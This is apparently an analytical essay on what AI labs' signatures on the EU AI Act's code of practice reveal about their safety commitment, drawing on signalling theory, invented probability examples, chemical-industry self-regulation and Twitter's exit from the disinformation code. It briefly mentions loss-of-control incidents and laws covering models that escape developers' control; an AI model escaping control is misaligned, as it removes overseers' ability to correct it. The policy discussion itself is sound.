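The Commission has generally responded that it doesn't have to take companies at their word. At a press briefing in September, Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He pointed out that the Commission can evaluate models itself, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

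The Commission has also brought in outside help. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford and a tool for complaints about possible breaches. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and how well people can monitor models. Mätzler also mentions a whistleblower tool, which could matter more than the other measures because a lab's own employees are best placed to know when an answer is false.

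The Office's staff is small for the job. Pisonero Hernández wrote in Agence Europe, before the enforcement powers took effect, that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 have to follow every model with systemic risk on the EU market, read the reports on each and deal with incidents as they happen. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading labs, which would let the regulator observe them more closely but would also require many more people.

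## Whether signing under legal pressure reveals more than a summit pledge

A signature can show what a lab wants, and it can also change what the lab does. A company with no interest in safety may sign a code and do all the work because it fears the regulator, while one that cares about safety may sign a pledge and do very little because it is short of staff. A signature on the EU code probably reveals only slightly more about a lab's motives than one on the Seoul commitments, because the law gives even an indifferent lab good reasons to sign. But the code, backed by the AI Act, constrains what a lab does afterwards much more than the Seoul commitments do.

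### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what employers can learn from an applicant's education when they can't observe how productive the applicant is. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y, in money and effort, and the more productive ones only y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level, y*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't bother with education if

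2 − y* < 1,

and the more productive ones get it if

2 − y*/2 > 1.

Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. In that range education sorts the workers perfectly, although it adds nothing to their productivity in the example. If y* were 0.5, every worker would get that much education, and employers would learn nothing from it.

A signal must therefore be easier to send for those who have the quality it is meant to show, not just hard to send. A demanding safety code could meet this condition, because a lab that already tests its models thoroughly mostly has to write down what it does, while a careless one has to hire testers and delay releases.

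Spence added in a footnote that education may bring other returns, which count as gains along with wages. Suppose every educated worker also gets a bonus of 0.6. If y* is 1.5, a less productive worker with an education ends up with 2 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1, which is more than the 1 they would get without it. Some of these workers will get educated for the bonus, so employers can no longer rely on education to tell the groups apart.

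The legal advantages of signing the code work like that bonus. The law firm Skadden (2025) wrote that staying out "will result in" more requests for information and access, while the Commission's own answers say only that it may. An executive who hears this from a lawyer has a reason to sign that is unrelated to safety. A more expensive signal would reduce the damage from the bonus. In Spence's example, any y* between 1.6 and 3.2 would separate the workers again. The Safety and Security chapter is expensive to carry out, but most of the expense comes after signing, and a lab can leave the code before incurring it.

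The research centre CSET applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down. This differs a little from Spence's version, in which everyone who sends the signal gives something up to send it. The table compares CSET's four mechanisms with their nearest equivalents in the Seoul commitments and the code.

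| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's example for AI | Nearest equivalent here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public promise | Public commitments to test models | The Seoul pledge, or the announcement of a signature |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | The staff and systems needed for a first Framework |
| Installment costs | Over the following years | Continuing verification of AI systems | Updated Model Reports and outside evaluations |
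| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to earn the money back | Investment in more interpretable models | Documentation that later helps to win customers |

The Seoul commitments rely almost entirely on tied hands, meaning that a lab would damage its reputation by breaking a public promise. The code adds sunk costs (spending up front) and instalments (spending over time), but mainly for labs with systemic-risk models. A lab that trains only small models takes on about as little by signing the safety chapter as it would by signing a pledge.

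But a summit pledge also carries some risk for the lab that makes it. Spence was writing about job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. AI labs are few, and they face the same regulators, customers and journalists every year, so a lab that breaks a summit pledge may find that people doubt its next one.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may see the costs differently from governments. Reflection AI's absence from a list that predated its first model, for example, was hardly meant as a signal. And the same fine may worry a start-up far more than it worries Google.

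### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the legal advantages matter. Suppose half of all labs are committed to safety, in the sense that they would do the work with nobody watching. If a is the share of committed labs that sign something and b the share of uncommitted labs that sign it, then the probability that a signer is committed is

a / (a + b),

and the probability that a refuser is committed is

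(1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b)).

The table compares an easy pledge with a demanding code, first when no law backs the code and then when signing it brings legal advantages. The last column shows how far an observer's estimate moves on average from the initial 0.50, counting both signers and refusers.

| What labs can sign | Committed labs that sign | Uncommitted labs that sign | Signer is committed | Refuser is committed | Average movement |
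|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap pledge | 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Demanding code, no law | 60% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Demanding code, legal advantages | 95% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.075 |

A signature is by far the most informative when the code is demanding and no law backs it, because many uncommitted labs then don't sign. Adding legal advantages leads most of them to sign, so a signature reveals hardly more about a lab's commitment than a summit pledge does. Refusal becomes more informative, since a committed lab now has very little reason not to sign. But only one in eight labs refuses on these figures, so an observer rarely gets to use this information.

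Nobody has measured these rates, and the results depend heavily on them. If only 50% of uncommitted labs signed the code with legal advantages, the probability that a signer is committed would be 0.66. If 95% did, signing would provide no evidence of commitment. The results also depend on the share of labs assumed to be committed. If that share is only a fifth, the probabilities in the last row fall to 0.23 for a signer and 0.06 for a refuser.

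When nearly every developer signs, a signature can't reveal much, whatever the gap between the two groups. Of eight large American and European developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI), seven signed the safety chapter. If four of the eight are committed and all four signed, then four of the seven signers, or 57%, are committed. A signature could therefore raise an observer's estimate that a developer is committed from 50% to at most 57%. The choice of these eight is arbitrary. Adding DeepSeek and Moonshot AI would leave more room for a signature to be informative, but those companies may have stayed out because they expect little contact with the AI Office.

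Such reasons make refusal weaker evidence that a lab lacks commitment. Suppose a tenth of labs in each group refuse because of something unrelated to safety, such as the copyright rules or a general dislike of European regulation, and the rest behave as in the last row. The probability that a refuser is committed then rises from 0.20 to 0.34, or to 0.40 if the share is a fifth. The probability that a signer is committed stays at 0.54 in both cases, because these objections remove the same proportion of signers from each group.

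Meta said it refused to sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures beyond the scope of the Act. If that was the real reason, the refusal is only weak evidence about Meta's attitude to safety. Someone who thinks it was a pretext can draw a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion would rest mostly on their suspicion.

### What choosing chapters reveals

A lab reveals more about its preferences when it can sign individual chapters than when it must accept or reject the whole code. Suppose a lab expects to gain €3 million from signing the safety chapter, but to lose €500,000 on transparency and €1.5 million on copyright. If it could sign only the whole code, it would sign because it would come out €1 million ahead, and nobody would learn that it disliked two of the chapters. When it can choose, it signs only the safety chapter, which shows that it dislikes the other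 two.

PYMNTS reported in July 2025 that AI developers had been asking the Commission to let them sign only some chapters, and that many in the creative industries were wary of the idea. Their worry was reasonable, because a lab could then get the benefits of the safety chapter without accepting the copyright chapter. But the option was useful to outside observers, who could learn more about xAI from its partial signature than they could have from a full one.

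A lab's decision about signing under legal pressure mostly reveals its approach to data. Spence pointed out that a characteristic may be a signal for some kinds of job but not for others. Similarly, a lab's refusal to make promises about crawlers is some evidence of how it wants to collect data, but very little evidence of whether it would hold back a dangerous model. The burden of signing is also relative to the alternatives. By leaving out the Copyright chapter, xAI showed only that it preferred to prove compliance in some other way, not that it objected to having a copyright policy.

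xAI's acceptance of the safety chapter is harder to read, because its Seoul promise to write a safety framework had already lowered the additional cost. Mistral's full signature shows only that no chapter looked too expensive in July 2025.

### Chemical companies that promised to pollute less

Researchers have studied voluntary codes in other industries for much longer, and the best-known case is discouraging for unenforced pledges. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Public trust in chemical companies had collapsed after accidents such as the leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Members had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association's policy was to expel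 persistent offenders, but it had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They used data on toxic emissions, which American factories must report to the government, from 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

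Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members, as one would expect if a code shields poor performers from criticism. This is a reason not to assume that a pledge shows good intentions. In the worked example, if 80% of committed labs and 90% of uncommitted ones sign, a signature slightly lowers the probability that a lab is committed, from 0.5 to 0.47.

Members also improved no faster than other companies. In one set of models they improved more slowly, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year at company level. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That second test had little data to draw on, because it depends on companies that joined or left, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 between 1990 and 1996. It is safer to conclude that they found no benefit from membership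 than that membership did harm.

The study has other weaknesses as evidence about motives. The trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, so some companies may have joined for the lobbying and adopted the programme because they had to. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have contributed to this by drawing attention to companies outside it.

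They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies check one another's safety. A federal regulator backs the institute. The institute twice gave its assessment to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Earlier research had judged the nuclear scheme highly successful, but the scheme also had fewer members and faced less economic competition.

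The Seoul commitments look much more like Responsible Care, because companies set their own targets and nobody is in charge of checking them. The EU code is closer to the nuclear scheme, because a regulator backs it. The chemical industry also moved toward outside checks. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

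King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that successful schemes discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that they also need clear and impartial evaluation. The code is backed by the threat of regulation, but whether it provides that kind of evaluation depends on how well the AI Office can check what labs send it.

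### Voluntary agreements under threat of a law

Economists have also modelled what happens when a regulator invites companies to act voluntarily and threatens legislation if they don't. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) found that a regulator and a single polluting company can always reach an agreement that benefits both, and that how much pollution the company cuts depends on how likely the legislation is.

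If a law would cost a company €10 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the company gains from any agreement that prevents the law and costs it less than €3 million. If the chance rises to 80%, it will accept an agreement costing up to €8 million. The company does more because the threat is stronger, though its motives are the same. With several companies, the agreement can fail because each may hope that the others will do enough to keep the law away.

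Segerson (2018) notes in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* that some scholars think voluntary approaches are most likely to work when backed by a strong regulatory threat. This supports the view that pressure improves conduct and undermines the idea that conduct under pressure reveals character.

Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, argued that firms accept such agreements because legislation would cost them more, even when the agreements are costly. Glachant also showed why a company might sign without meaning to comply. Most such agreements aren't legally binding, so the regulator can punish a company only by bringing in the law later. For example, keeping the agreement might cost a company 5 now, while the later law would cost it 6, including lobbying. A company that values next year's costs at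 90% of today's treats the law as costing 5.4, so it complies. A company that values them at 80% treats the law as costing 4.8, so it signs but doesn't comply, and waits for the law.

That trick works badly with the EU code, because the law already exists and a signature can't postpone it. The first year's good-faith allowance was a partial exception, since a lab could have signed in August 2025 to get a year of leniency without a firm plan for the year after. This is another reason to give little weight to when a lab signed and more to what it has done since the allowance ended.

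The existing law also removes some of the free-riding that Segerson and Miceli worried about. The AI Act has already passed, so no lab can rely on others to prevent it, and each must comply itself.

Regulators can choose how much companies benefit from signing a voluntary code. Innes and Sam (2008) describe an American pollution programme whose organisers said that taking part would not affect enforcement, and a later one, Performance Track, that rewarded participants with lighter regulation. The first kind of programme attracts fewer companies that only want favourable treatment, so joining it is stronger evidence of commitment. The EU chose to reward signatories. That was probably sensible if the aim was to get labs to follow the code, but it made signing weaker evidence that a lab is committed to it.

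### Twitter's exit from the disinformation code

The EU had tried a similar combination of code and law before, for online disinformation. Twitter and other companies signed a strengthened version of the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation in June 2022. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October. In February 2023 the Commission criticised Twitter's first report under the code for lacking data, and in May Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, announced that Twitter had left the code.

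Breton added that Twitter's obligations remained, because the Digital Services Act would apply to the largest platforms from late August. In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against the company, by then called X, partly over its measures against manipulation. Two years later the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, but not for disinformation.

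The case shows that a signature does little to bind a company once its management changes its mind. Twitter's earlier managers had signed the code, but the new owner withdrew from it within months of taking over, and no penalty in the code stopped him. The law still bound X on the same terms as the platforms that stayed.

Twitter's exit was much more informative than its signature had been. Most large platforms remained in the code at the time, so leaving set Twitter apart, just as refusal does in the last row of the worked example. The exit's meaning was still debatable, because Musk has described his aim for the platform as free speech, and someone who sincerely thought the code encouraged censorship would also have left.

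xAI has the same controlling owner, which makes the precedent relevant to its signature on the safety chapter. But one exit from a code about moderating speech is thin evidence for what he would do about a code on dangerous models. xAI was still on the Commission's list in September 2026, after the first year's leniency had ended, and that counts a little in its favour.

### Promises kept without a law

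Supporters of summit pledges can argue that keeping a pledge reveals a great deal about a lab, even if signing it reveals almost nothing. No regulator would have punished a lab for ignoring the Seoul deadline, so a lab that published a serious framework on time did so for its own reasons, which might include reputation as well as safety.

The example can be extended to show this. Suppose 80% of the committed labs that signed the cheap pledge publish a good framework by the deadline, against 30% of the uncommitted ones. A lab that signs and delivers is then committed with a probability of

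(0.90 × 0.80) / (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.75,

exactly the figure for signing a demanding code with no law behind it. A lab that signs and doesn't deliver falls to 0.24.

Now suppose the law leads 95% of committed signatories of the EU code to comply, and 85% of uncommitted ones. A lab that signs and complies then has only a 57% chance of being committed. On these figures, 79% of all labs sign the code and comply, while only 48% sign the pledge and keep it. Legal pressure makes compliance more common but weaker as evidence of commitment. The law is therefore the better way to get dangerous models tested, but keeping the pledge is better evidence of how a lab would behave if the law disappeared.

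By this reasoning, how the two newer labs that made the Seoul pledge followed through on it is better evidence of their motives than their signatures on the Code. xAI published an incomplete draft on time and finished it late, while Mistral appears to have published nothing. A missed deadline is weaker evidence of a small lab's motives than of a large one's, though, because a small lab may have lacked the staff to meet it.

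The best reply in favour of the code is that signing it creates continuing obligations. A lab with a systemic-risk model has to keep paying for evaluators, reports and security for as long as it remains a signatory, and it has to show its work to the EU's AI Office, which can question it. An insincere lab can write one good document for a summit, but it would find it harder to seem sincere through several Model Reports, each with samples of the model's outputs. If such a lab left the code or started to send poor reports, somebody would notice.

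The labs' reports go to the AI Office and are mostly confidential. The Office may in time learn a good deal about which labs are sincere, but the public mostly sees the list of signatories, which is the least informative evidence.

The code constrains a lab more than a summit pledge does, mostly because of the AI Act, which also applies to labs that don't sign. By signing, a lab also publicly accepts a detailed standard, which makes it harder to argue later that outside testing or reporting an incident within two days was too much to expect.

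### Overlap with American state laws

American states have begun to require safety documents similar to those under the code, so better documents since 2025 don't prove that the code is working. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish frameworks when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

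Both laws also cover incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York will give them 72 hours, while signatories of the EU code have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. A lab that sells its models in all three places would probably build one reporting system around the shortest deadlines. An observer couldn't tell from that system which of the three sets of rules had led the lab to build it.

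xAI's documents show how hard it is to separate the causes. It had promised a framework at Seoul, it signed the EU's safety chapter in 2025, and it reissued the framework that December with a statement that it complied with SB 53. Any of the three could explain why a framework exists.

California's SB 53 was probably not the reason xAI added harmful manipulation to its framework in June 2026. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers mass-casualty weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. It doesn't include large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, which is one of the four risks in the EU code's safety chapter. xAI cited that chapter in footnotes when it made the change.

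Even then, the cause may be the chapter itself rather than xAI's signature on it. Companies that haven't signed also have to explain their measures to the AI Office, which appears to judge them against the code. A fairer test would compare xAI with a similar lab that didn't sign. If Meta's framework came to cover the same four risks in similar detail, xAI's signature would have made little difference.

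Mistral may eventually provide a cleaner case. At the speed assumed earlier for its 10-megawatt French cluster, a training run would need about 230 days to reach California's threshold, so SB 53 probably doesn't cover the company yet. If Mistral now publishes a Safety and Security Framework for Large 4, neither the American laws nor the Seoul pledge would explain it well, since Mistral had made that pledge but still had not published a framework by June 2026.
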